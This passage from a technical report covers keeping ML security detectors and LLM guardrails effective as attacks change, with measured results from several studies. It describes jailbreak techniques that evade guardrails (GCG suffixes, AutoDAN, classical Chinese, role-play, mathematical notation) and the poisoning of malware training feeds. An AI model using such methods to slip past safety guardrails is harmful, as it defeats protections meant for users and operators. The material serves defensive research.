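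On the main dataset, active monitoring was less accurate than the self-labelled detector. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful responses and 81.5% of all attempts. It did much better than the self-labelled detector on two automated attack methods that were absent from the dataset. Active monitoring caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks, while the self-labelled detector caught 10%. For GCG, which adds a computer-generated string of characters to the request, active monitoring caught 79% and the self-labelled detector 14%.

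The two methods also complement each other on familiar attacks. Of the jailbreaks that the self-labelled detector missed, 57% produced a harmful response, and active monitoring could detect three-quarters of those. Because active monitoring produces more false alarms and requires the model's response, Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag new attacks for analysts, not to retrain the detector automatically. Analysts can then label a few examples of each new attack before the detector learns to ignore it.

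### What the jailbreak result assumes

The study assumes that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. An attacker who tested prompts against the detector could look for a sudden change that the detector can't adapt to. The study also assumes that the right label for a given prompt never changes, so it doesn't cover policy changes. It leaves out attacks spread over several messages and jailbreaks written for a single request.

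Part of the timeline is simulated. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks come from 76 texts on JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them, so each text appears about 40 times on average. The researchers drew ten texts for each day, favouring those that were popular or quickly gaining votes, and combined each with a different harmful request. Texts that a detector was trained on one week will often appear again the next, which may make the drift gentler than in real traffic.

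Jailbreaks also make up about one in six prompts in the dataset, a far higher share than in most deployed systems. Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are jailbreaks. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the detector would label about 100 harmless prompts as jailbreaks, along with the 100 real ones, so half of the "jailbreak" examples in the next training set would be mislabeled. In the study's dataset, the same rate would produce about 20 mislabeled examples and almost 3,900 correct ones.

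The result is good evidence that self-labelling can track slow changes in familiar attacks between human checks, but it does not justify removing those checks.

### Self-labelling malware

Self-labelling has proved harder with malware. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* reports that self-labelling alone gave worse results on both datasets than no retraining. On the Windows files, F1 fell from 66.3 to 60.3 when the model labelled the 10% of new files it was most confident about, using the same confidence threshold for both classes, and to 56.1 when it labelled 80%.

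ADAPT, by Alam and colleagues, is a more careful version. Each month it goes through four steps:

1. It accepts the model's confident predictions as labels, with a separate threshold for each class.
2. It makes altered copies of the labelled samples by swapping some feature values with those of other samples in the same class. After the first round, it keeps a copy only if the model still gives it the same label.
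3. It blends pairs of samples and their labels, which makes the model less overconfident.
4. It retrains the model on all of this together with the original human-labelled data.

The thresholds are separate because the models are less confident about malware. For one model, they started at 0.97 for harmless apps and 0.70 for malware. An app with an 80% probability of being malware therefore enters the training set as malware, while one with an 80% probability of being harmless is left out. The high threshold for harmless apps keeps more disguised malware from being labelled harmless, but the lower threshold for malware causes more harmless apps to be labelled as malware. ADAPT then moves each threshold towards the model's average confidence in that class for the month.

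These are the F1 scores for the type of model that did best with ADAPT on each dataset:

| Dataset | No updates | ADAPT | Retraining on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android, Drebin features, 2019–2021 | 44.9 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| Android, API Graph, 2012–2018 | 57.0 | 76.8 | 89.0 |
| Windows, BODMAS, 2019–2020 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Windows, EMBER, 2018 | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| PDF files, 2012 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.8 |

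ADAPT helped most on the Android data, where drift was worst, but it still scored more than ten points below retraining with true labels. On the Drebin data, it lowered the false negative rate only from 65.6% to 56.6%. It did not help a random forest on EMBER, whose score went from 86.3 to 86.2. A version that also identified malware families classified 7% to 10% of samples from new families as harmless.

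Adding a few human labels made a large difference. On the Drebin data, a conventional model scored 62.5 with labels for 50 randomly chosen apps a month, and 81.3 with labels for the 50 apps whose classification was most uncertain. Adding ADAPT raised this only to 81.7. These scores are not comparable with those in the table, because 50 well-chosen labels could hardly help more than true labels for every app. On API Graph, adding ADAPT to 50 chosen labels cut the false negative rate from 15.8% to 9.6% but raised the false positive rate from 0.4% to 0.8%. A security agent that acts on every alarm would therefore act against twice as many harmless apps.

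The order of the steps also matters when combining human labelling with self-labelling. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* has people label a few files and retrains the model before letting the retrained model label more. Self-labels helped most when people labelled less than 2% of the files, and the best results came from self-labelling only another 10% to 20%. With more human labels, errors in the self-labels could cancel out their benefit.

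*SEED* (2026) learns from unlabelled samples as well as 50 to 250 human labels a month, and it beat an adapted version of CADE at every labelling budget. On API Graph, though, partial labelling reduced detection of malware from earlier periods. Any update can cause this kind of forgetting.

### Adapting without labels

A model can also adapt to new inputs without labels. *MADCAT* (Roh, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) describes an Android malware detector in which an encoder summarises each app and a classifier uses the summary to judge whether the app is malicious. During initial training, 30% of each app's features are hidden, and the encoder learns to summarise the rest well enough for a third component to reconstruct the hidden ones. Training the classifier on these summaries requires labels, but training the encoder does not. After deployment, the encoder therefore continues its training on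 new apps, while the classifier stays the same.

The researchers trained MADCAT on API Graph apps from 2012 to 2014 and tested it on each month from 2015 to 2018. Its F1 was consistently higher than that of a conventional detector that was not updated. But the main experiment still needed true labels, which the researchers used to pick equal numbers of harmless and malicious apps for each update. When they used the model's own predictions instead, its scores were slightly lower but still above the conventional detector's.

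MADCAT's improvement was mainly on harmless apps. On malware, it was about as accurate as the conventional detector and sometimes slightly worse. It may therefore reduce false alarms after ordinary software changes, but an operator whose audits show that misses are rising needs another method. Because the classifier never receives new labels, MADCAT also can't learn that an organisation has banned a tool it used to permit.

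Inputs that change more slowly reduce the need for new labels in the first place. *Trident* combines a conventional decision-tree model with rules about what a program does when it runs, such as how it hides files. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the rules from one month of malware, and the researchers discarded every rule that flagged any of about 7,000 harmless files. The final decision is a majority vote among the decision trees, the rules and the language model. These are average results over the following year:

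| Detector | Malware caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, no updates | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Decision trees, retrained monthly with labels for 1% of new files | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| *Trident*, no updates | 96.4% | 0.03% |

The test files date from 2019 and 2020, so they might have been in the language model's training data. To check, the researchers wrote new rules from malware first seen in 2026, after the model's training data ended. The rules alone caught 93.9% of a separate set of 2026 malware, close to the 94.2% caught by rules alone in the older data. The main drawback is that every file has to run in an isolated environment, which can take five minutes or more, and some malware behaves harmlessly there.

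### Keeping contaminated data out

Any system that learns from new data gives attackers a chance to influence what it learns. They might try to make the model accept their malware or block a competitor's harmless program. Contaminated data can have either wrong or correct labels.

Wrong labels can come from other security tools. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) studies training data labelled by antivirus products and shows that attackers can exploit those products' mistakes. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) examines labels from a separate classifier. Every evasive file that the classifier misses enters the training set labelled as harmless, just as in self-labelling.

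Correct labels don't fully protect retraining from attackers. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) considers attackers who submit specially altered but harmless programs to the public feeds from which defenders collect samples. A system that retrains on the most unusual samples may select these programs. Even if an analyst labels them correctly, training on them could still shift the model's decision boundary.

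The operator therefore needs several defences:

- **Provenance.** Record where each sample came from, when it arrived, and who or what labelled it. Limit the share of new training data that any one source can supply. If a source later proves unreliable, the operator can remove its samples and retrain.
- **Human confirmation.** Have a person check samples from every large group of unfamiliar cases before they enter training, including groups that the model considers harmless. An antivirus verdict or a model's own label should not count as confirmation.
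- **A trusted set kept apart.** Keep a collection of cases that people have confirmed, restrict who can change it, and never use it for training. Compare the old and new models on it after each update.

*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) models a defender who has a separate set of this kind, as well as private training data and incoming samples. The average score on such a set can miss a targeted attack, because contamination aimed at one program may leave all other results unchanged. The operator should therefore compare results for each attack family and each important harmless program. The operator should also add newly confirmed attacks from audits and incidents to the trusted set, since testing on it cannot reveal that a model has learned to miss a family the set doesn't contain.

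The same checks apply to synthetic training data, which can reproduce the mistakes of the model that generated it. If a new model does worse on the trusted set, the operator can find which source caused the decline by retraining the model several times, each time leaving out the newest samples from one source.

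## Updating and releasing without losing detection

Retraining a detector on newly labelled attacks also changes its answers on old ones. Suppose an operator tests an update on 1,000 known attacks. The old version catches 900 and the new version 930, so the detection rate rises by three percentage points. Comparing the versions attack by attack shows that the update also lost some detections:

| | New version catches | New version misses |
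|---|---|---|
| Old version caught | 860 | 40 |
| Old version missed | 70 | 30 |

The 40 attacks that only the old version caught are negative flips, cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate divides them by all the cases tested:

negative flip rate = 40 / 1,000 = 4%

The positive flip rate is 70 / 1,000, or 7%. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual measure of forgetting, the fall in accuracy on old data, equals the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate. Here it is 4% − 7% = −3%, which looks like pure improvement because an update with 30 positive flips and no negative ones would get the same score.

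The harm depends on which attacks flipped. In this invented breakdown, most of them are ransomware:

| Attack type | Attacks | Old version caught | New version caught | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 100 | 95 | 68 | 30 |
| Password stealers | 300 | 270 | 290 | 3 |
| Banking trojans | 250 | 225 | 236 | 4 |
| Spyware | 350 | 310 | 336 | 3 |

The average improved even though ransomware detection fell from 95% to 68%. Old attacks also remain in use. Ghiani and colleagues note that a fairly small number of Android malware families dominate for years, with new variants continuing to appear. Antivirus products can recognise an exact copy of a known file by its signature, but not a slightly modified copy, which the learned model then has to detect.

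### Which data to train on

An operator can train a fresh model on all past data, train a fresh model on a recent window, or fine-tune the existing model on new data mixed with some stored examples, which is called replay. Suppose 100,000 labelled samples arrive each month for three years, with an update every month:

| Method | Samples in the 36th update | Samples over all 36 updates | Old attacks in the training data |
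|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 3.6 million | 66.6 million | All of them |
| Last 12 months | 1.2 million | 36.6 million | None older than a year |
| New month plus 5,000 stored samples | 105,000 | 3.8 million | A small selection |

An antivirus company may have too many samples to train on all of them. Ghiani and colleagues cite a figure of about 450,000 new malware samples a day. But a team whose analysts label 80 samples a day collects only about 29,000 a year, and can usually train on all of them.

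Haque and colleagues compared update methods on the LAMDA Android data by training a neural network one year at a time. They either fine-tuned it on the new year alone, added replay with a buffer of 200 samples, or retrained from scratch on everything so far. Fine-tuning on new data alone resembles a recent window, except that the model starts from its old weights. These are F1 scores averaged over the test data from all years:

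| Last year of training | New data only | New data with replay | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 77.8 | 77.9 | 77.1 |
| 2022 | 75.9 | 77.0 | 85.0 |
| 2024 | 82.5 | 84.8 | 87.9 |
| 2025 | 72.7 | 80.6 | 88.5 |

Replaying old data made no difference at first but mattered more as the history grew. The drop in the last row probably occurred because the 2025 data contain almost no malware, so the final update trained the model almost entirely on harmless apps. Replay prevented much of the damage. An operator who fine-tunes after a period with few attacks should therefore add old attacks to the training data.

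Forgetting was far worse when the model had to name the malware family. After training on 2024 data, F1 was 81.8 with all data, 13.3 with new data only and 12.5 with replay. There were 154 families, so the 200-sample replay buffer had room for little more than one sample per family. A replay collection should include several examples of every family that still matters, along with harmless programs that past versions of the model wrongly flagged.

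Old examples can also have outdated labels. After the Nmap ban described earlier, for example, replaying last year's scans as "harmless" would teach the detector the old policy. The operator has to relabel or remove such examples before replay, whether they come from a small buffer or the full archive.

### A penalty for lost detections

Ghiani and colleagues tried to reduce negative flips directly, with a method called positive-congruent training. During an update, the software compares the new model's scores for each training sample with the old model's and adds a penalty for the difference:

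penalty = (1 + 0.5c) × ½ × ‖new scores − old scores‖²

Here c is 1 if the old model classified the sample correctly and 0 if it did not. Suppose the old model gave a malicious app a score of 1 for "harmless" and 3 for "malicious", and the new model gives it 2 for each. Both scores have moved by 1, so half the squared distance is 1 and the penalty is 1.5. If the old model had been wrong about the app, the penalty for the same movement would have been 1.0. The method therefore also penalizes changes that correct the old model's mistakes, though less heavily.

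The researchers tested this on the TESSERACT apps and on ELSA, a set of 75,000 Android apps from 2017 to 2019, a tenth of them malicious. They updated a small neural network every three months, training on 80% of each period's apps and testing on the rest. The table gives average results for malware in TESSERACT. "Past" means the current period and all earlier ones, and "future" means the current period and all later ones.

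| Update method | Past: malware caught | Past: negative flips | Future: malware caught | Future: negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 84.9% | 2.92% | 70.8% | 2.09% |
| New data with replay | 85.7% | 2.28% | 69.6% | 1.82% |
| New data with penalty | 81.3% | 1.75% | 61.9% | 0.76% |
| Replay and penalty | 81.4% | 1.33% | 64.0% | 0.65% |
| Replay and learning without forgetting | 84.9% | 1.51% | 71.6% | 1.08% |
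| All data | 92.3% | 0.54% | 71.1% | 1.04% |

Out of 1,000 malicious apps from current and future periods, the penalty prevented about 13 negative flips per update but left 89 more apps undetected. Part of the loss in detection may come from a stricter threshold, because precision rose from 84% to 90%. The paper does not compare the methods at equal false positive rates, which an operator would need to do before choosing one.

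On ELSA, the penalty lowered detection much less, from 84.0% to 83.7%, while reducing flips on past data from 3.17% to 1.05%. With a larger neural network that takes an app's code instructions as input, detection again fell sharply, from 76.3% to 63.9%, as flips fell from 7.1% to 3.4%. Flip rate alone is not enough to judge an update, because a detector that catches less malware also has fewer detections to lose.

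Learning without forgetting, an older method that also keeps new outputs close to old ones, looks like a better trade-off on TESSERACT. Combined with replay, it roughly halved the flips without lowering detection. Training on all data did even better on past malware and about equally well on future malware. The penalty is therefore mainly of interest to operators who cannot retrain on all data.

Ghiani and colleagues assume that the training labels are correct. If some are wrong, the software may count an old mistake as correct and protect it with the higher penalty. They recommend their method where letting an old threat back in would do serious harm, and suggest prioritizing new detections where malware soon becomes obsolete.

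### Keeping an agent's old skills

Agents trained by reinforcement learning can forget how to handle an old attacker while practising against a new one. *Knowledge Retention for Generic Reinforcement Learning Policies in Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Sylvester and de Lemos, University of Kent, 2025) describes an attempt to prevent this without replaying old attacks. The method modifies proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that improves an agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) in small steps.

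Their version keeps a frozen copy of the old policy and penalises the new one for departing from it. For each action the agent takes, r is the probability that the new policy gives the action divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. The penalty is

(r − 1) − ln r

If the probability is unchanged, r is 1 and the penalty is zero. If it drops from 80% to 40%, r is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.19. A drop to 8% gives a penalty of 1.40. The researchers multiplied the penalty by 0.002 before adding it to the training objective. A much larger multiplier would stop the agent from learning about the new attacker, and a much smaller one would let it forget the old attacker.

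They tested the agents in CAGE Challenge 2, a simulation in which an attacker tries to disrupt a server on a small network. The attacker called Meander explores one part of the network at a time, while BLine knows the layout and heads straight for the server. Each agent trained for 600,000 steps against one attacker and then 400,000 against the other. The table shows average losses per test round with simulated staff on the network, so lower is better:

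| Training | Loss against Meander | Loss against BLine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLine, then Meander, standard | 30.0 | 70.0 | 100.0 |
| BLine, then Meander, with penalty | 28.2 | 31.2 | 59.4 |
| Meander, then BLine, standard | 31.0 | 19.2 | 50.2 |
| Meander, then BLine, with penalty | 25.7 | 23.8 | 49.5 |

The standard agent lost 24.9 points against BLine before it trained against Meander, and almost three times as many afterward. The penalty prevented most of that increase. When the agents trained against Meander first, the penalty preserved more of their skill against Meander but made them worse against BLine, so the total barely changed.

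Sylvester and de Lemos report an average improvement of 22.11% across four comparisons, two with simulated staff and two without, which range from 1.5% to 40.6%. The penalty did not preserve all of the agent's old skill. Without simulated staff, the agent's loss against BLine rose from 12.6 to 21.7 after it trained against Meander. One possible reason is that the software calculates the penalty only in situations that arise with the new attacker, so the penalty may not protect responses needed only against the old one.

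The researchers then added a third attacker that explores like Meander before following a direct path like BLine. Two agents that had already trained against both earlier attackers kept or improved their results. But for an agent trained against the mixed attacker first, then BLine, then Meander, the loss against BLine rose from 20.9 to 37.4. A larger multiplier would have helped, though the right value differed between training sequences.

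To choose that value, an operator has to test the agent against its old attackers, so the old simulations must be kept working even though training does not need them. The study also does not compare the penalty with training against all attackers at once, so it does not show how much performance the agent loses by using the penalty instead.

### Testing the new version

No update method guarantees that an agent will still detect every attack it detected before, so every update needs a release gate. This is a fixed set of test results that the update must reach before deployment. The gate should use at least two frozen test sets. One is the trusted set described earlier, with its attacks sorted by type. The other holds cases that arrived after the new model's training data ended. The operator runs the old and new versions on both sets, using the complete software and the thresholds intended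 for live use.

Separate limits for each attack type stop a gain in one from paying for a loss in another. For the invented update above, a gate might require that:

- the overall detection rate does not fall;
- no attack type loses more than two percentage points;
- negative flips stay below 1% of known attacks;
- no attack on a short list of critical ones flips;
- the false positive rate stays within its limit on each group of harmless programs.

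The update passes the first test and fails the second and third. Real limits depend on the system. The next section gives the limits that the company Sangfor set for its guardrail.

If none of the 50 attacks of one type in a small group flips, the true flip rate could still be almost 6%. Strict limits on many groups also produce false alarms, just as drift tests on many features do. With 20 independent limits and a 5% chance of failing each by luck, about 64% of sound updates would fail at least one. The operator should examine the flipped cases and add similar ones to the test before deciding whether to release the update. Retraining with new random settings until a version passes is unsafe, because that version may have passed that test set by luck. A second, rarely used test set can check for this.

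When an update fails for one attack type, the operator can add other examples of that type to the training data and try again. In an emergency, the operator could run both versions and flag whatever either one flags. This would catch 970 of the 1,000 attacks, but it would also produce the false alarms of both versions.

An agent's release gate also has to cover its behaviour. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends basing release decisions on both outcomes and process measures, such as how often an agent breaks a constraint. The scenarios and component records from the behavioural audit can supply the process measures.

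### CrowdStrike's July 2024 update

An update can pass its pre-release tests and still be unsafe to send everywhere at once. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update to its Falcon protection software that crashed Windows machines around the world, disrupting organisations including hospitals and airlines. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, under 1% of the total, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, a news report from the following week.

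CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the update as behavioural heuristics, separate from the AI models that run on customers' machines. The update contained new rules for recognising attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data.

The fault had been there since February. A new type of rule could refer to 21 input fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. Until July, every rule of this type accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never had to read the missing value. One of the July rules required a particular match in that field, so the software tried to read past the end of its list of values, and the machine crashed.

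Several checks missed the mismatch. All 12 automated test cases accepted anything in the 21st field. The program that validated new rules assumed the software would provide 21 values. Earlier rules of the same type had worked on customers' machines, which may have made the type look proven, but none had used the faulty part.

A retrained detector can fail in the same way, for instance if it expects a new input that the software on some machines does not collect. So the operator should test each new version inside the real software, with real values for every input. CrowdStrike has since added checks on the number of inputs and now tests every new rule.

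CrowdStrike also concluded that it should release each such update in stages. Under its new procedure, an update that passes an initial trial goes to successively larger groups of machines. CrowdStrike waits after each group to collect data and rolls the update back if problems appear. Customers can also choose when and where to install these updates. If the July update had stopped after reaching 8,500 of the affected machines, 99.9% of the crashes would not have happened.

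### A silent run, then a staged release

Before releasing a new version, the operator can run it alongside the old one. Both receive the same traffic, but only the old version's decisions take effect. Analysts then label the events on which the two disagree, without knowing which version flagged them.

Take the detector from the audit example, which processes 1,000,000 events a month, including 1,000 attacks. Suppose the month's traffic produces the same flips as the test set:

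| | Events | Attacks | Harmless events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the old version flags | 540 | 40 | 500 |
| Only the new version flags | 670 | 70 | 600 |

With 1,210 labels, the operator learns that the new version catches 30 more attacks and raises 100 more false alarms. Measuring recall from a random sample took about 100,000 labels in the earlier example. The comparison needs fewer labels because events on which the versions agree cannot affect the difference between them. It does not measure attacks that both versions miss, so the regular audit has to continue.

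For a security agent, the silent run records the actions the new version would have taken. As with replayed incidents, once the new version chooses a different action from the deployed version, the operator has to test what follows in a simulator or on an isolated network.

The new version can then go live on about 1% of machines. These should include every operating system and type of machine in use, but critical servers should wait until a later stage. If the version works well, the operator might extend it to 10%, then half, then all. Rarer faults are likely to show up only in a larger first group. For a 95% chance of seeing a crash that affects one machine in 1,000, the group needs about 3,000 machines.

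A small release is much less useful for finding lost detections. In the example, 1% of machines would face about ten attacks a month, with an expected 0.4 negative flips among them. The frozen test sets and the silent run have to find lost detections, while the staged release mainly tests for crashes, slow performance, false alarms and harmful actions.

The operator should write down the conditions for stopping before the release begins, for example:

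- more machines than usual crash or stop reporting;
- the share of events flagged moves outside the range seen in the silent run;
- decisions take longer than a set limit;
- an agent isolates more than a set number of machines in an hour, or touches a protected server without approval.

The release process must treat a machine that stops reporting as a possible failure, because a crashed machine cannot send an error report. Software should halt the release when any of these conditions occurs, without waiting for someone to read a dashboard.

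While an update waits between stages, machines on the old version remain exposed to whatever attack prompted it. Many crashes show up within minutes, but false alarms tied to office hours or weekly backups may take days to appear. For an urgent update, the operator can shorten the stages, or use a narrow temporary rule that goes through the same stages more quickly.

A rollback has to restore every component that changed, not just the model, using the record kept at the last release. The operator should rehearse the rollback on working machines and on one that cannot start normally. The July update left machines restarting repeatedly, and a machine in that state may be unable to download a correction.

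Restoring an old agent does not reconnect the machines that the new one isolated, so the operator needs a log of the new agent's actions and a way to reverse each one. Predictions from the faulty version should also stay out of later training data until somebody has checked them.

### What EU law requires after a change

The European Union's AI Act adds legal duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. Three of its articles matter most for a system that changes after release:

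- Article 15 requires providers to limit the risk that a system which keeps learning will absorb its own biased outputs. It also requires suitable protection against manipulated training data.
- Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification".
- Article 72 requires providers to monitor the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan.

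The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a substantial modification as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a learning system are not substantial modifications if the provider specified them in advance. A provider that expects to retrain regularly should therefore describe the retraining procedure and its performance limits in the original assessment.

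Many security-only tools will fall outside these duties. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* reports that, under the Act's preamble, components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components of critical infrastructure, and that the Commission's draft guidelines take the same position. It adds that such a system may still be high-risk as part of a regulated product. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a Commission document that expected security components in internet-connected devices to be high-risk on this basis.

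*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since narrowed the definition of a safety component to systems that protect people's health and safety or property, or whose failure endangers them. It could be hard to tell whether an agent that can disconnect hospital equipment meets that definition, so its provider should get legal advice.

The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026). The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by September 2, 2027 (Steptoe, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*).

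## A complete update cycle in production: Sangfor's guardrail

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows one guardrail through six updates, from v0, which went live on March 30, 2026, to v6. The security company Sangfor runs it for customers whose products use language models. The guardrail is itself a language model, with 1.7 billion parameters, and labels each request or exchange as harmful or harmless.

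Each update dealt with one new threat. Three of the threats were jailbreak techniques that put familiar harmful requests into unfamiliar forms, namely classical Chinese, role-play and mathematical notation. The other three were harmful topics in ordinary language: misinformation about territorial sovereignty, misinformation that could cause physical harm, and help with gambling.

### Confirming a threat

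An update starts only after Sangfor's analysts confirm a threat. They describe it, including what separates harmful cases from harmless ones, and collect at least 30 examples. They learn of new jailbreak techniques from customers, internal attack exercises, research papers and security forums. They hear about new harmful topics mostly from customers, such as a bank that notices gambling requests getting past the guardrail.

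To find topics that nobody has reported, software gives each conversation a novelty score. It represents the meaning of the conversation as a list of numbers and finds the ten most similar training examples:

novelty = average of (1 − similarity) over those ten examples

If the similarities average 0.55, the score is 0.45. The threshold is the score that 1% of the training examples exceed when the software compares each one with the rest. About 1% of familiar traffic, or 1,000 of every 100,000 conversations, will therefore exceed it. To reduce the number analysts must review, the software groups similar high-scoring conversations and sends them only groups of at least 30. The analysts then decide whether a group is a new kind of harm, harmless drift or noise. The paper does not report how many threats the score found.

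### Writing the training examples

Thirty examples are too few for training, so several language models write about 4,000 more, half of them harmful. Examples written by models are called synthetic data.

For a jailbreak technique, the models derive rewriting rules from the examples and apply them to plain requests that analysts have already labelled. Each rewritten request keeps its label. The models rewrite harmless requests too, so that the guardrail doesn't learn to treat all classical Chinese as dangerous. For a new topic, the models write requests that imitate the examples, as well as harmless requests on the same subject, such as how to discourage gambling.

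A language model then checks each record's format and label, using rules based on the boundary the analysts described. For jailbreak techniques, another check ensures the batch covers ten categories of harm. Records that fail go back for rewriting.

The label check matters because language models often mislabel what they write. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), by researchers at Apple, advises treating such labels as weak and cleaning them. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) measured how much checking helps. One model defends an example's label and two others judge it, and the example enters the training set only if both judges agree. A guardrail trained this way was right on 85% of human-labelled test cases, compared with 58% without any check and 53% when a single model revised its own work. The first guardrail scored 99% on synthetic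 test cases, so testing only on synthetic data would have overestimated its accuracy.

Synthetic attacks can also differ from real ones in style. For two guardrails at JPMorgan, *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) had a second model try to tell synthetic attacks from real queries, and used its explanations to improve the next batch. In tests on real queries only, the average F1 score across harmful and harmless queries was 0.92 for prompt injection, compared with 0.86 when the attacks came from a single attempt. For off-topic requests, it was 0.66, compared with 0.45.

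However, all the harmful training examples in that study were synthetic and all the harmless ones were real, so the guardrails may partly have learned to recognise synthetic text, much as Fomin's classifiers could recognise which collection a prompt came from. Sangfor's method avoids this shortcut because models write both the harmful and the harmless examples.

### Choosing the training mix: the gambling update

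Before training, the deployed guardrail classifies each new record eight times. A record counts as hard if the guardrail misclassifies it at least once or has an average confidence of 0.8 or lower. The system keeps every hard record. It also adds one easy record for every four hard ones with the label that the guardrail handles worse, and one for every two with the other label. The guardrail's verdicts affect which records enter the training set but, unlike in self-labelling, don't determine their labels.

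On gambling, v0 mostly erred by missing harmful requests. The totals in the paper imply 1,520 hard harmful records and 560 hard harmless ones, which gives this mix:

- Harmful: 1,520 + 0.25 × 1,520 = 1,900
- Harmless: 560 + 0.5 × 560 = 840

Ming and colleagues compared this mix with three others on 357 harmful and 399 harmless test cases:

| Training mix | New records | Harmful cases caught | False positives | F1 |
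|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (v0) | 0 | 152 (42.6%) | 71 (17.8%) | 52.4 |
| Hard records only | 2,080 | 321 (89.9%) | 35 (8.8%) | 90.1 |
| Hard, with more easy harmful records | 2,980 | 345 (96.6%) | 32 (8.0%) | 94.0 |
| Hard, with more easy harmless records (chosen) | 2,740 | 353 (98.9%) | 6 (1.5%) | 98.6 |
| Whole batch | 4,000 | 346 (96.9%) | 8 (2.0%) | 97.3 |

Training on hard records alone did worse for two likely reasons. About 73% of those records were harmful, so the model trained on few harmless conversations about gambling and flagged too many of them. The hard records also leave out clear cases, and since each update trains a fresh model, the new model may never have learned the cases the deployed one classified easily. The second reason may matter more, because the chosen mix, which did better, was still 69% harmful.

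The third row of results is less reliable than the others because its total implies about 2,280 harmful records, and the batch should have contained only about 2,000.

On role-play, v0 erred in the other direction. It caught 97.4% of attacks but also flagged 66.9% of harmless requests. Training on hard records alone again did worse than the chosen mix, catching 89.4% of attacks instead of 97.7%. (The paper gives an F1 of 89.4 for the hard records, but its error rates imply about 93.6.)

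In both updates, training on the whole batch worked about as well as training on the selected mix. Selection therefore mainly reduces the amount of training data, and an operator with smaller batches could reasonably use all of it.

### Training and the release gate

The system trains each new version from the original base model on all the data retained so far. Keeping the old data limits forgetting, and starting from the base model means that a failed update leaves no trace in the next version. The release gate then has three outcomes:

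| Test result | Next step |
|---|---|
| F1 on the new threat is below 90 | Write new training data |
| F1 on the new threat is at least 95, and no earlier threat has dropped by more than 5 points | Release |
| Anything else | Corrective training |

Corrective training uses reinforcement learning that penalizes missed attacks more than false positives. Two of the six updates needed it. It raised F1 from 92.7 to 96.7 on classical Chinese and from 93.5 to 98.4 on role-play. If an update fails twice, analysts take over.

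A typical update takes about 16 hours: two for analyst work, five for writing examples, three for checking and selecting them, and six for training. Corrective training adds eight hours. Sangfor's manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat. These figures exclude the time before anyone noticed the threat, which may be longer than the update.

Between April and June, Sangfor faced 15 new threats, and the system produced updates that passed Sangfor's own gate for 14 of them. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which the models that write the examples handle poorly. Analysts had previously handled three or four threats a month. The paper gives detailed results for only six of the 15 threats.

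### Results over six updates

These are the F1 scores for each threat immediately before its update, immediately after it, and in the final version:

| Threat | Before | After | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese (v1) | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Territorial misinformation (v2) | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Physical-harm misinformation (v3) | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Gambling (v4) | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
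| Role-play (v5) | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical notation (v6) | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The guardrail continued to cover old threats as new ones arrived. The researchers repeated all six updates with three other base models that had two to eight billion parameters, and the final versions scored at least 95.6 on every threat.

They also tested the guardrail on published jailbreak attacks that they had not used for training. F1 rose from 74.8 to 94.0 on classical Chinese, from 82.2 to 97.1 on role-play and from 71.5 to 92.4 on logical notation. These test sets contain no harmless cases, so precision is automatically 100% and F1 is higher than recall, which equals F1 / (2 − F1). The final version missed about 11%, 6% and 14% of the attacks, a large improvement on v0, which missed 30% to 44%.

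Performance on six general safety benchmarks changed little overall:

| Benchmark (F1) | v0 | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 86.3 | 86.4 | 86.7 | 87.4 | 87.1 | 86.3 | 88.5 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.5 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 87.0 | 86.5 | 86.3 | 86.6 |
| XSTest | 79.7 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 83.1 | 83.7 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| OpenAI moderation | 77.0 | 77.3 | 78.2 | 77.8 | 73.8 | 77.0 | 76.8 |
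| ChiSafetyBench | 88.5 | 90.5 | 88.5 | 89.2 | 92.4 | 92.7 | 91.6 |
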